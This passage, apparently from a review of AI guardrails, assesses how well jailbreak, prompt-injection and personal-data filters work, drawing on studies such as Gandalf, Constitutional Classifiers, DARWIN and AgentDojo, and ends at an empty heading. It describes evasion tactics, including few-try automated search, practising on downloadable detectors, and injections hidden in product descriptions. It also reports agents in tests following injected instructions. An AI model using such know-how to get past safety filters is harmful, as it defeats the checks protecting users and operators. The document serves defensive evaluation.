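Nasr and colleagues think filters are useful as part of a defence and can stop unsophisticated attackers, but that adding more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem. A company that runs a chatbot could reply that its attackers face a harder task than those in these tests, because it limits the number of messages, bans suspicious accounts and never shows anyone a score.

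Limiting the number of tries would help against some methods. One well-known gradient attack makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, which almost any service would notice. But the automated search needed far fewer tries. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 21 to 46 tries, depending on the filter. A limit of 20 would have stopped at least half of the successful attacks if the attacker couldn't open a second account.

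Hiding a filter's scores protects it less than it seems to, because an attacker who knows that a shop uses Prompt Guard can download the model and test attacks on it without anyone counting the attempts. An attacker can't download a hosted service such as Model Armor, but Hackett and colleagues found that practising on an open detector can help against hosted services too. An attacker can also sign up as a customer of the hosted service and practise on it directly.

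Account bans work best when the attacker is the person typing. If a seller hides a prompt injection in a product description, the filter flags the conversation of a customer who asked about the product, so a ban would punish the customer instead of the seller. The seller may never learn whether the attack worked on customers, which makes it harder to adapt. However, the seller can test the attack first by asking the chatbot about the product from an ordinary customer account.

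### What Gandalf's players managed

Of the evidence in this section, Lakera's game Gandalf best shows how ordinary people fare against layered defences. Players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, and each level adds or changes a defence. An attack succeeds when the player learns the password, so nobody has to judge what the player intended.

For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used the game as an experiment. In October and November 2024 they collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. They randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of application. Three of the levels each tested one defence: a search for particular words, a second language model that judged the conversation, or detailed instructions to the chatbot. The last level combined all three.

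Of the players who reached the combined defence, only 2.9% beat it on a general chatbot, 6.3% on a summarising tool and 6.4% on a chatbot restricted to certain topics. These players were better than average, because they had already beaten each defence separately. But this was a game, and some who failed may have got bored.

These low rates are compatible with the 100% in Nasr and colleagues' contest, because Pfister and colleagues measured the share of attackers who succeeded, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as beaten if anyone succeeded. If each of 100 attackers independently has a 2.9% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. The share of attackers who succeed is more relevant to an operator who can tolerate an occasional success. Whether anyone succeeds is more relevant if one success would be a disaster or the winner is likely to publish the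 method.

The layers helped because they caught different attacks. When Pfister and colleagues sent the last prompt of each session to each of the three single defences, only 14.5% of the attacks triggered all three.

They also tested a simple ban that ends a session after the filters have flagged a set number of messages. With the limit set at three flagged messages, the combined defence stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the separate defences had caught, because the filters had flagged the players' earlier attempts. This supports the operators' argument, but the researchers applied the ban retrospectively, to sessions from a game that had no ban. Players who knew about the ban would probably have been more careful, and could have started a new session.

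How often harmless users lose their sessions depends on the filter's false-alarm rate. Suppose a session ends after three flags, a customer sends 20 harmless messages, and false alarms occur independently. About one such customer in 1,000 would lose the session at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about one in three at 10%. Pfister and colleagues found that stricter limits ended more harmless sessions, but they used only 60 prompts, which they had written to cause false alarms, so a real application should end fewer.

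Lakera has an interest in showing that layers of filters work, but the study doesn't test Lakera Guard. Guarding a single password is also a narrow task, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest evidence that filters can withstand determined attackers comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An untrained person would need many reliable answers to make such a weapon, so they argue that blocking universal jailbreaks removes most of the danger even if some individual answers get through.

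The "constitution" is a list of what the filters should allow and forbid. It might permit explanations of school chemistry, for example, and forbid help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate many harmful and harmless examples. The researchers then translate, reword and disguise these examples, and train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, and the other estimates, after every token of the model's answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

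For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six answered in about the same detail as the unprotected model.

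The early version also refused a great many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version, aimed at chemical weapons, which raised refusals in Anthropic's ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreaks held out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Human testers spent their thousands of hours on the early version, so their results don't show that the second version was equally strong.

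The early version did far better against human attackers than any of the four filters did on AgentDojo, though its attackers had a much harder task. It would have failed under the rule Nasr and colleagues used, which counts a defense as broken after one successful attack, because its attackers did extract some harmful information.

The filters also have different jobs. An output classifier can recognise detailed instructions for a chemical weapon whatever trick produced them, so it can catch an attack that the input filter missed. When an injection makes an agent send an ordinary email, the output contains nothing comparable to recognise. Anthropic's success therefore gives a shop little reason to expect that a filter will protect its refund tool.

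*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that adds two-stage classifiers and probes that read the model's activations, as Fomin's detector does. The UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and others outside Anthropic attacked several versions of it.

### Training a guard against an attacker that keeps changing

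Nasr and colleagues broke several defences that had been trained on fixed collections of attacks. They point out that in image recognition, where researchers have studied the problem for longer, training gave real robustness only when it generated new attacks against the current version of the model. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a guard model.

DARWIN pairs a guard with an automated attacker that keeps a growing collection of ways to disguise a request. In each round, the attacker looks for disguises that fool the current guard, and the guard trains on the results. The attacker also disguises harmless requests, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat every disguised request as harmful.

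The guard started as Qwen3Guard. The finished attacker fooled Qwen3Guard on 99.7% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, in fewer than three tries on average. A bypass counted if the request kept its harmful meaning, whether or not a model would have answered it.

Training raised the guard's average recall on nine public benchmarks from 84.7% to 95.0%. To measure how much of this gain came from the changing attacker, Qi and colleagues trained another guard on a fixed set of attacks written by the finished attacker. That guard reached 89.6%, so about half of the gain came from training on better attacks and half from updating the attacks as the guard improved.

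The nine benchmarks are static, so a more relevant test used families of attack left out of training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the guard and 26% against the final one. When the attacker's collection stayed fixed during training, the final rate was 49%. The drop from 54% to 26% is a substantial improvement, but a guard that still misses about a quarter of unfamiliar attacks needs other protections behind it.

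The guard gained recall while still passing nearly all the harmless prompts in six ordinary collections. It also passed 80% of the harmless prompts in a collection designed to resemble harmful requests, compared with 59% for the rival that scored best on harmful prompts. This result depended on disguising harmless requests during training. When they were left undisguised, the guard passed only 59% of that collection, and when training included no harmless requests, it passed 25%, although recall rose in both cases.

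### A proof that no set of guardrails is complete

An attacker can keep adapting as long as some adversarial prompt can get past the guardrail. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no guardrail can stop every such prompt. He works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. His proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's later version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

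Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof of it. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Prompts can have any length, so there are infinitely many of them.
2. Infinitely many of these are unacceptable under the operator's policy, because adding harmless text to an unacceptable prompt produces a longer one.
3. Choose a number n. Only finitely many computer programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many unacceptable prompts x, it is therefore true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
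4. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some x. Someone could then write a program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
5. That program is short. It consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
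6. A program of 10,020 bits would then output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow from the proof as written. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, while a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is unacceptable. For example, a prompt might consist of a plainly harmful request followed by a very long string of random characters. Possibly no checker can prove that only a long program can output this prompt, but a filter can still detect the harmful request and block the prompt.

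The proof also assumes that a program can go through the unacceptable prompts one by one, which requires some way to identify them. And a guardrail can block a prompt without proving that it is harmful. For example, a filter that blocks everything is useless, but no prompt gets past it. A proof about useful guardrails would have to use the requirement that harmless prompts get through, and this one doesn't.

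Real models accept prompts only up to a certain length, so Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for a finite number of prompts. This version has an additional problem, because in one of its two cases the statement that the checker fails to verify is false, and a checker should reject false statements. A complete list of the unacceptable prompts of limited length could also exist in principle. Vassilev's practical objection, that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt, is more convincing than the theorem.

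His conclusion may still be right about the guardrails people use in practice. Nasr and colleagues provide better evidence for it, since their experiments produced prompts that worked.

Even if the proof did establish that such prompts exist, it wouldn't show how many there are, whether a model would follow them or how long an attacker would need to find one. Vassilev notes that it gives attackers no method for finding them. In a NIST news release, he says the aim should be to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Buyers therefore learn more from the number of tries, the hours of work and the share of attackers who succeed than from a claim that nobody has yet broken the product.

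## Testing the filter inside a whole application

Most of the tests described so far gave a filter a piece of text and recorded the filter's output. An application test runs the complete system, including the model, its tools and any other filters, and counts how many attacks end in harm and how many ordinary tasks still get done. Good results in one kind of test don't guarantee good results in the other.

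### The same filter in two tests

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested a filter both on its own and inside a whole application. The filter was Gemma 2 9B, a general-purpose model that Ray told to rate how likely an action was to break a security policy. In the test of the filter on its own, it rated 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, the agent benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used. Its AUC was 0.81, which means that when an attacker's goal was paired with an ordinary task, the filter rated the attacker's goal as riskier about four times out of five.

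Ray then put the filter inside a working agent, where it checked each tool call before the call ran. At the threshold that blocked most on the banking tasks, it stopped 35% of all calls. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, which could easily be chance, and the share of tasks completed fell from 41% to 33%. One likely reason is that the earlier filter test used written goals, while the agent produced individual tool calls, and a call that pays a thief can look much like one that pays a landlord.

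On AgentDojo's office tasks, the attack failed all 560 times with no filter. As with the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini, a good filter and a useless one would look the same in such a test, so testers also need to run the application without the filter.

Ray did this for two other filters across all four groups of AgentDojo tasks:

| Filter | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
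|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18% |

The smaller model nearly eliminated the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On the office tasks, where no attacks succeeded even without the filter, it cut the share of tasks completed from 26% to 16%. The two filters had different thresholds, so the table doesn't show that smaller models make better filters.

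An agent can also respond to a block by trying something else. Ray reran 389 cases with and without each filter and compared the results case by case. With the 3B filter, 34 attacks succeeded only when the filter was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With the 7B filter, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be random, because 45 attacks succeeded against the agent without a filter in one run of these cases and 38 in another. Ray also proves that testing a filter on its own can't establish whether it will prevent an agent's violations. Two agents can behave identically without a filter and get identical scores from it, but a test with the filter on can show that one stops safely after a block while the other attempts a new violation.

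### Why a framework has no bypass rate of its own

NeMo Guardrails relies on other components to check text, so its bypass rate depends on which rails are switched on, which model does the checking and what instructions that model receives.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an IBM benchmark from February 2025, contains a poor result that readers could easily mistake for a verdict on the whole framework. The researchers built an input rail "inspired by" one in NVIDIA's documentation, in which a language model vets each prompt. They added instructions of their own and rearranged the template. The model was apparently Vicuna-13b, an early open chatbot. On a collection of 376 attacks and 10,327 harmless prompts, the rail had a recall of 0.519 and a precision of 0.029. The last column here is calculated from the published figures:

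| Defence | Attacks caught | Precision | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b's own refusals | 45.7% | 15.9% | about 9% |
| NeMo-style input rail | 51.9% | 2.9% | about 63% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7% | 45.3% | about 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 94.4% | 39.8% | about 5% |

Blocking prompts at random would have given a precision of 3.5%, so this rail was worse than chance. Compared with Vicuna's own refusals, it caught about 23 more attacks and blocked roughly 5,600 more harmless prompts. But a developer can also configure NeMo Guardrails to call Llama Guard, and the same product would then presumably have caught about as many attacks while blocking 2% of the harmless prompts instead of 63%.

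The rail did better on the benchmark's other collection, with a recall of 0.847 and a precision of 0.311. The researchers call the harder collection "out-of-distribution", but that label applies only to the detectors they trained themselves, so the rail's lower scores on it don't show that the rail is worse at detecting unfamiliar attacks. Attacks also made up only 3.5% of the harder collection, compared with 16% of the other, which by itself lowers precision.

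NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* describes a scan of one sample chatbot in four versions: the bare model, the model with general instructions, the model with instructions and dialogue rails, and the model with instructions, dialogue rails, and checks on input and output. The scanner, garak, sends a large set of known attacks, and NVIDIA gives a protection rate for each version and type of attack. One of the underlying reports, NVIDIA's *garak run*, dates from December 2023, so the rates are even older than IBM's.

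More recent guidance from NVIDIA puts less emphasis on attacks. *Evaluate Configuration* tells developers to measure how well replies comply with the application's policies, how many model calls and tokens the guardrails use, and how much delay they add. *Evaluation Methodology* defines a policy's compliance rate as the share of applicable interactions that comply with it. The overall rate is a weighted average of these rates. If a shop's application complies fully with three policies but only 60% of the time with its refund policy, and all four have equal weight, the overall rate is still 90%. NVIDIA therefore advises checking each policy separately.

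NVIDIA has also published results for its own guardrails in *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*. According to an AI-generated summary on the page, the first guardrail raised detection of policy violations from 75% to 83% and added about half a second of delay. Further guardrails brought detection close to 99% with little extra delay. The 75% before any guardrail presumably comes from the model's own refusals, so reporting only the 99% would overstate the guardrails' effect.

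NVIDIA claims on a product page that five guardrails improve compliance by 1.5 times, under a heading that reads "over 1.4x". An increase from 75% to 99% is only 1.3 times, so these claims must rest on a different test or a different way of counting. Without the starting rate, a buyer can't tell how many violations remain.

### Retrieved documents

Filter tests usually give the guard one prompt, but in an application the guard may also receive documents fetched to help the model answer, and even harmless documents can change its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five related passages from Wikipedia. The guards were three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models given Llama Guard's instructions.

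The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing its verdict on 24% of the requests. About nine in ten of those changes were from correct to wrong, which implies that its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points.

She and her colleagues then had the guards judge models' replies, with and without the passages included alongside the original request. Including the passages changed an average of 8.4% of verdicts. The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdicts least often of the three Llama Guards, although it had changed them most often when judging requests. Good results on requests are therefore weak evidence that a guard will work well on replies.

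The length of the added text doesn't seem to be the main cause, because a single passage produced most of the changes. Having the guard reason for longer, or telling it to take the documents into account, helped only slightly. An application can avoid the problem at the input by checking the customer's message before adding any documents, but it then needs a separate check for attacks hidden in the documents.

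### Reasoning and final answers

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can contain harmful details even when the answer is a refusal. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and final answers. They collected 5,000 examples, each containing all three parts, from four models, two of which had their refusals deliberately suppressed. Three other AI models labelled each text by majority vote, and people labelled the texts for which these models gave no usable evidence.

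These are F1 scores, with a calculated row for a program that flags everything:

| Guard | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| Flagging everything | about 73% | about 63% | about 62% |

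The average F1 score is more than nine points lower for reasoning than for prompts. F1 tends to fall when fewer items are unsafe, and 46% of the reasoning texts were unsafe, compared with 57% of the prompts. The program that flags everything loses about ten points for this reason alone, so the average drop is weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning is harder to judge.

The evidence is much stronger for particular guards. WildGuard lost 27 points on reasoning, far more than the mix of items can explain, while YuFeng-XGuard lost only four. WildGuard's good results on prompts in earlier sections are therefore a poor reason to use it on reasoning. If the application discards the reasoning instead of showing it to users, a missed harmful passage there does less damage than one in the final answer.

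### Tool calls

Llama Guard may miss a forbidden tool call that contains no harmful subject matter. Ray ran Llama Guard 3 on a hand-made set of 60 tool calls and on the written goals from AgentDojo. It flagged 85% of the violations in the hand-made set but only 54% of AgentDojo's injections. The false-alarm rates were similar, at 9% and 10%, so a stricter threshold on one set can't explain the gap.

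The 54% is 19 of 35 injections, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 70%. It also measures the filter alone, since Llama Guard was given only the attacker's goal and none of the agent's activity. Ray attributes the gap to Llama Guard's categories, which don't cover all of an agent's rules. For example, an instruction to issue a refund is normal from a manager but an attack when it comes from a product description.

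A filter can tell an authorised tool call from an identical unauthorised one only if it knows where the instruction came from. To test this, Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user and the other followed an instruction in a tool's output. A filter that reads only the call must score 50%. When Ray also provided the source, Qwen2.5 3B gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 56% of pairs, counting ties as half, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 97%. Of the two, however, only the 7B model failed to reduce attacks significantly in the working agent. Recognising a source that a tester has clearly labelled may be easier than working it out during a long task.

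### What each layer stopped

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports separately what the input filter, the model and the output filter each stopped on three large, unnamed cloud platforms. The researchers used the same language model on all three and set every filter to its strictest level. They sent 123 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts, and finished testing before 10 March 2025.

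| Result | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks blocked by the input filter | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| With input filters off: refused by the model | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| With input filters off: blocked by the output filter | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| With input filters off: harmful answer delivered | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter | 1 | 6 | 131 |

Without help from any filter, the model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks (89%), far more than Platform 1's input filter stopped. Testing that filter alone would give a miss rate of 47%, but testing the whole application would show that only 4% of the jailbreaks produced a harmful answer. If a company later switched to a model with weaker refusals, that 4% would rise towards 47%.

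The model answered only 14 jailbreaks, so the output filters were tested on a small sample. They caught between 8 and 13 of these, depending on the platform. Platform 3 caught 8, which gives a 95% interval of about 33% to 79%, so its true rate could be close to that of Platform 1 or even Platform 2.

Platform 3's input filter caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2's, but it blocked 131 harmless prompts, compared with 6 for Platform 2. Of those 131 prompts, 95 were questions about mathematics. Platform 2 was clearly the better choice at these settings, although a company might get a different result with its own settings. Unit 42's parent company sells products for protecting AI systems, but it had little reason to favour one anonymous platform over another.

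### When filters fail together

Adding a second filter helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose a shop uses two filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of attacks get past both.

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 attacks use a disguise that neither filter can detect. Each filter misses those 50 and about 50 of the other 950, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. If the misses among the 950 are independent, about three of those attacks get past both filters. That brings the total to about 53, more than five times as many as before.

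For two filters with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of attacks that pass both is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses, which is 0 in the first case and about 0.47 in the second. If it were 1, both filters would miss the same 100 attacks and the second filter would be useless. An attacker who discovers a disguise that gets past both filters can use it every time, which fits Nasr and colleagues' view that adding filters doesn't solve the underlying problem.

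Adding a second filter can increase false alarms. If each filter blocks 1% of harmless messages, the pair blocks about 2% when their errors are independent and 1% when they coincide. Two filters that make the same mistakes therefore annoy fewer customers, but the second one adds less protection.

Unit 42's results suggest that such overlap occurs in practice. With Platform 1's input filter off, its output filter missed five of the 14 jailbreaks that the model answered. With the input filter on, the output filter caught two harmful answers and five got past both filters. The input filter therefore seems to have stopped seven of the 14, but none of the five that the output filter had missed. If the two filters' misses were independent, the chance of this would be about 1%.

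That calculation assumes that the model answered the same 14 jailbreaks both times. Unit 42's account is also inconsistent. It says the first experiment used only input filters but reports blocks by output filters, and it counts 51 misses for Platform 1 where subtraction gives 58. On Platforms 2 and 3, no harmful answers got through when the input filters were on, so a second layer can help. To measure how much, a tester has to send the same attacks to both filters and count the ones that pass both. Multiplying two published miss rates usually overstates how well the pair works.

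### Testing in service

Test results for a whole application can go out of date when someone changes the model, its instructions, a threshold or a rail, so developers can rerun a set of attacks and harmless messages before each release. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) describes an open-source platform for running such tests. A developer can use it to test a NeMo Guardrails configuration on one machine and run larger evaluations on a cluster. EvalHub also works with garak, the attack scanner used in NVIDIA's tests. Hosted guardrails also need tests between releases because they can change without notice.

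A new release can have the same overall bypass rate as the old one but miss different attacks. It might catch 30 that the old one missed and miss 30 that the old one caught. If the new misses all involve refunds, the shop has become less safe. Comparing the releases item by item, as Ray did for runs with and without a filter, would reveal this. Developers should also add newly discovered attacks to the set but report them separately, because otherwise a rising bypass rate might only mean that the test had become harder.

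A test set can't show how often the filter is wrong about real customers' messages. Staff could label a sample, but privacy rules or contracts may forbid them to read it. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) of Microsoft propose having a second model estimate whether each of the filter's verdicts is correct. They train or prompt this model with labelled public data, so nobody has to read the private messages. The method needs only the filter's verdicts, so it can also work with a hosted service.

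They tested the idea on 13 public datasets, each time leaving out the dataset used for the test, as Fomin did. The three guards were right about 58%, 68% and 69% of the time, so accepting every verdict would be right equally often. GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples, in its best version for each guard, judged 84%, 79% and 83% of the verdicts correctly, with the largest gain for the weakest guard.

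These gains might not carry over to a shop. The datasets contain many attacks, and a guard that classifies 99% of ordinary messages correctly leaves little room for improvement. With the weakest guard, two versions of the GPT-5.4 method improved results on 11 of the 13 datasets, and one of the two exceptions was the only dataset made up entirely of harmless text. Faulkner and colleagues had no real customer traffic and used open guards instead of commercial ones.

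The method is also better at ranking verdicts than at estimating how many are wrong. Some of the smaller models tested give a probability that each verdict is correct. Even in the best case, these probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, so averaging them wouldn't give a company a reliable estimate of its guard's error rate. But verdicts with higher probabilities were correct more often. Depending on the guard, the best model could select 24% to 36% of verdicts, of which no more than 10% were wrong. The company could accept those and send the rest to a stronger guard, though it would then be checking most of its traffic twice.

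Some companies don't let even another model read the messages. For them, Faulkner and colleagues tried converting each message into a string of ones and zeros with random noise added, which is meant to prevent anyone from recovering the text. This worked much less well, and at the same 10% error rate it could pick out 14% of verdicts for one guard and less than 2% for the other two. They used Presidio to remove personal data before the conversion, so this version's privacy depends partly on how many identifiers Presidio finds.

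## How well personal-data filters find identifiers

Testers score a personal-data filter by comparing the text spans it flags against labels that people or programs have added to the same texts. Each label gives an identifier's start, end and type. Recall is the share of labeled identifiers that the filter finds, and precision is the share of flagged spans that match a label. Both depend on what counts as a match, and published tests use different rules for this.

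### One sentence under four rules

A customer of the online shop might write, "I'm Priya Nair of 12 Mill Lane, Leeds, and you can reach my husband Tom Nair on 0113 496 0182 about order 20260503." Suppose the annotators mark two names, an address and a phone number, and leave the order number unmarked. The filter marks five spans. It gets both names right, but marks only "Leeds" in the address, and labels the phone number as an account number and the order number as a date.

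| Rule for a match | Matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same span, same type | 2 | 50% | 40% |
| Same span, any type | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| Overlapping span, same type | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| Overlapping span, any type | 4 | 100% | 80% |

The filter's output is the same in every row, but recall doubles from the first rule to the last. The last rule gives perfect recall even though "12 Mill Lane" is still readable in the masked message. The second rule is probably the most useful for privacy, because a phone number hidden under the wrong label is still hidden. But that rule can be too strict, since a mask that also covers the comma after an address fails an exact match even though nothing leaks.

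Recall also depends on how it is averaged. A micro-average counts all identifiers together, which gives a recall of 50% under the strictest rule. A macro-average gives every type of identifier equal weight, however rare. It averages the recall for each type (100% for names, 0% for addresses and 0% for phone numbers), which gives 33%.

The scoring rule can change how models compare. In *PII-Bench*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2025) scored language models on long texts that each mention seven or eight people. When the models only had to find the right span, DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 score of 0.945 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.948. When they also had to name the identifier's type and the person it belonged to, DeepSeek-V3 fell to 0.658 and Claude only to 0.910.

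### Presidio's recall from 0.07 to 1.00

Published recall figures for Presidio range from near zero to perfect. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest, on a test in 25 languages. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) reports a middling figure on tutoring sessions. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) reports perfect recall for masking medical and legal conversations.

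| Data | What the filter had to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in 25 languages | Highly sensitive details, such as religion and health | 0.07 | – |
| Records in 25 languages | Less sensitive details, such as city and job title | 0.23 | – |
| Medical and legal conversations | Locations | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics tutoring | All types together | 0.747 | 0.254 |
| Medical and legal conversations | Phone numbers | 0.78 | 0.98 |
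| Medical and legal conversations | Dates | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Medical and legal conversations | Email addresses | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows have no precision figure because false alarms have no sensitivity level. Most of the variation in results comes from what the testers asked Presidio to find and the text they gave it.

### Types that Presidio has no recogniser for

Vats and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow had a language model write 13,427 fictional records, such as emails, chat transcripts and log entries. The records contain 324,078 marked identifiers of 51 types and vary in nine properties, including language, subject, format and length. Covering every combination would have taken almost 10.9 million records, so the team planned a smaller set in which every pair of values, such as Hindi and chat transcript, would occur at least once. The finished set covers 98.2%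 of the pairs.

They ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language. Their main score accepts any overlap but requires the right type:

| Detector | F1, overlapping spans | F1, exact spans | Recall on highly sensitive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI's privacy filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
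| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

GLiNER is an open model that looks for whatever types of identifier the user specifies. Presidio's F1 falls from 0.195 to 0.063 when averaged over types instead of individual identifiers, because for many types it found almost no identifiers. Presidio also missed nearly all shortened or masked mentions.

The highly sensitive group consists of religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, crime, medical information, allergies and date of birth. Presidio's standard types include a single label for nationality, religion and politics, and seemingly none for illnesses or convictions. The two language models received written instructions that covered the legal categories of sensitive data. Vats and colleagues describe Presidio's set-up only as regular expressions with spaCy's named-entity model. They mapped Presidio's labels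 to their 51 types but don't report adding recognisers for the types it lacks.

Presidio probably missed further matches because of the scoring rules. The benchmark marks every full name three times, once as a whole and once each for the given name and the surname. If the types must agree, a filter with a single label for people can match only one of the three. Presidio was also at a disadvantage because most of its built-in rules are designed for English, and 24 of the 25 languages are not English. But it came last in English as well, so language can't be the whole explanation.

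The 0.07 score is relevant to a company that wants to hide its customers' illnesses, because standard Presidio won't hide them. But it understates how well Presidio finds the identifiers it looks for. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which proposes a rival system, has a better design for measuring that. It runs Presidio with all the built-in English recognisers and scores it only on types that both systems can detect. This design hides gaps in coverage, so a buyer needs both kinds of test.

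The language models' lead on sensitive details may also be smaller in real text. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that generated records may state a religion or an illness unusually clearly. Customers often mention such details more vaguely.

### Numbers that look like identifiers

In a mathematics lesson, a fraction such as 4/12 looks like a date, and the digits after a decimal point can look like a driving licence number. Zhou and colleagues built the MathEd-PII benchmark from 115,620 messages in 1,000 sessions on an American tutoring platform. They ran Presidio 2.2 with its default recognisers and their own rules for schools, course numbers and school grades. They mapped the results to 17 types of identifier, including names, locations, web addresses, phone numbers and dates.

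With spaCy's large English model, Presidio found 74.7% of the identifiers (recall), but only 25.4% of the spans it marked were correct (precision). A newer spaCy model raised recall to 78.1% and lowered precision to 23.0%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the language models by F1, had 76.4% recall and 88.8% precision. Presidio therefore missed about as many identifiers as Gemini but marked far more harmless text.

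Dates and driving licences account for nearly all of that difference. Of about 4,360 false alarms, 3,386 were strings wrongly flagged as dates, in a benchmark with only three or four real ones. Another 344 were flagged as driving licences, and none of Presidio's licence detections were correct. By these counts, switching off the date recogniser would raise Presidio's precision to about 60% and barely reduce recall. Switching off the licence recogniser too would raise precision to about 70%. F1 would then be about 0.72 instead of 0.379, close to the 0.732 that GPT-5.2 scored with a basic prompt but below Gemini's 0.821.

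A real user might well make such changes. The tutoring platform had already masked these transcripts with its own version of Presidio, which didn't mask dates. The precision comparison is therefore harsh on Presidio.

The benchmark may overstate recall because it doesn't count identifiers that both the platform's filter, Presidio, and a language model missed. Zhou and colleagues never saw the original text, because the platform had removed the identifiers before sharing the data. They had the language model judge which of the platform's masks hid real personal data, invent replacements and look for identifiers that the platform had missed. People checked a sample of its work and corrected its instructions. The model found missed identifiers in 201 messages, mostly names. In simulated examples based on these failures, Presidio finds a name in a greeting when it is capitalized but misses it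 in lower case.

Most of the improvement came from replacing Presidio with a language model. Zhou and colleagues credit much of the language models' success to telling them about the mathematics, but the figures don't strongly support this. Gemini scored 0.818 with a basic prompt and 0.821 when it also received a label for mathematical passages, while a general warning about mathematics lowered its score to 0.796.

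### Fixed formats and free text

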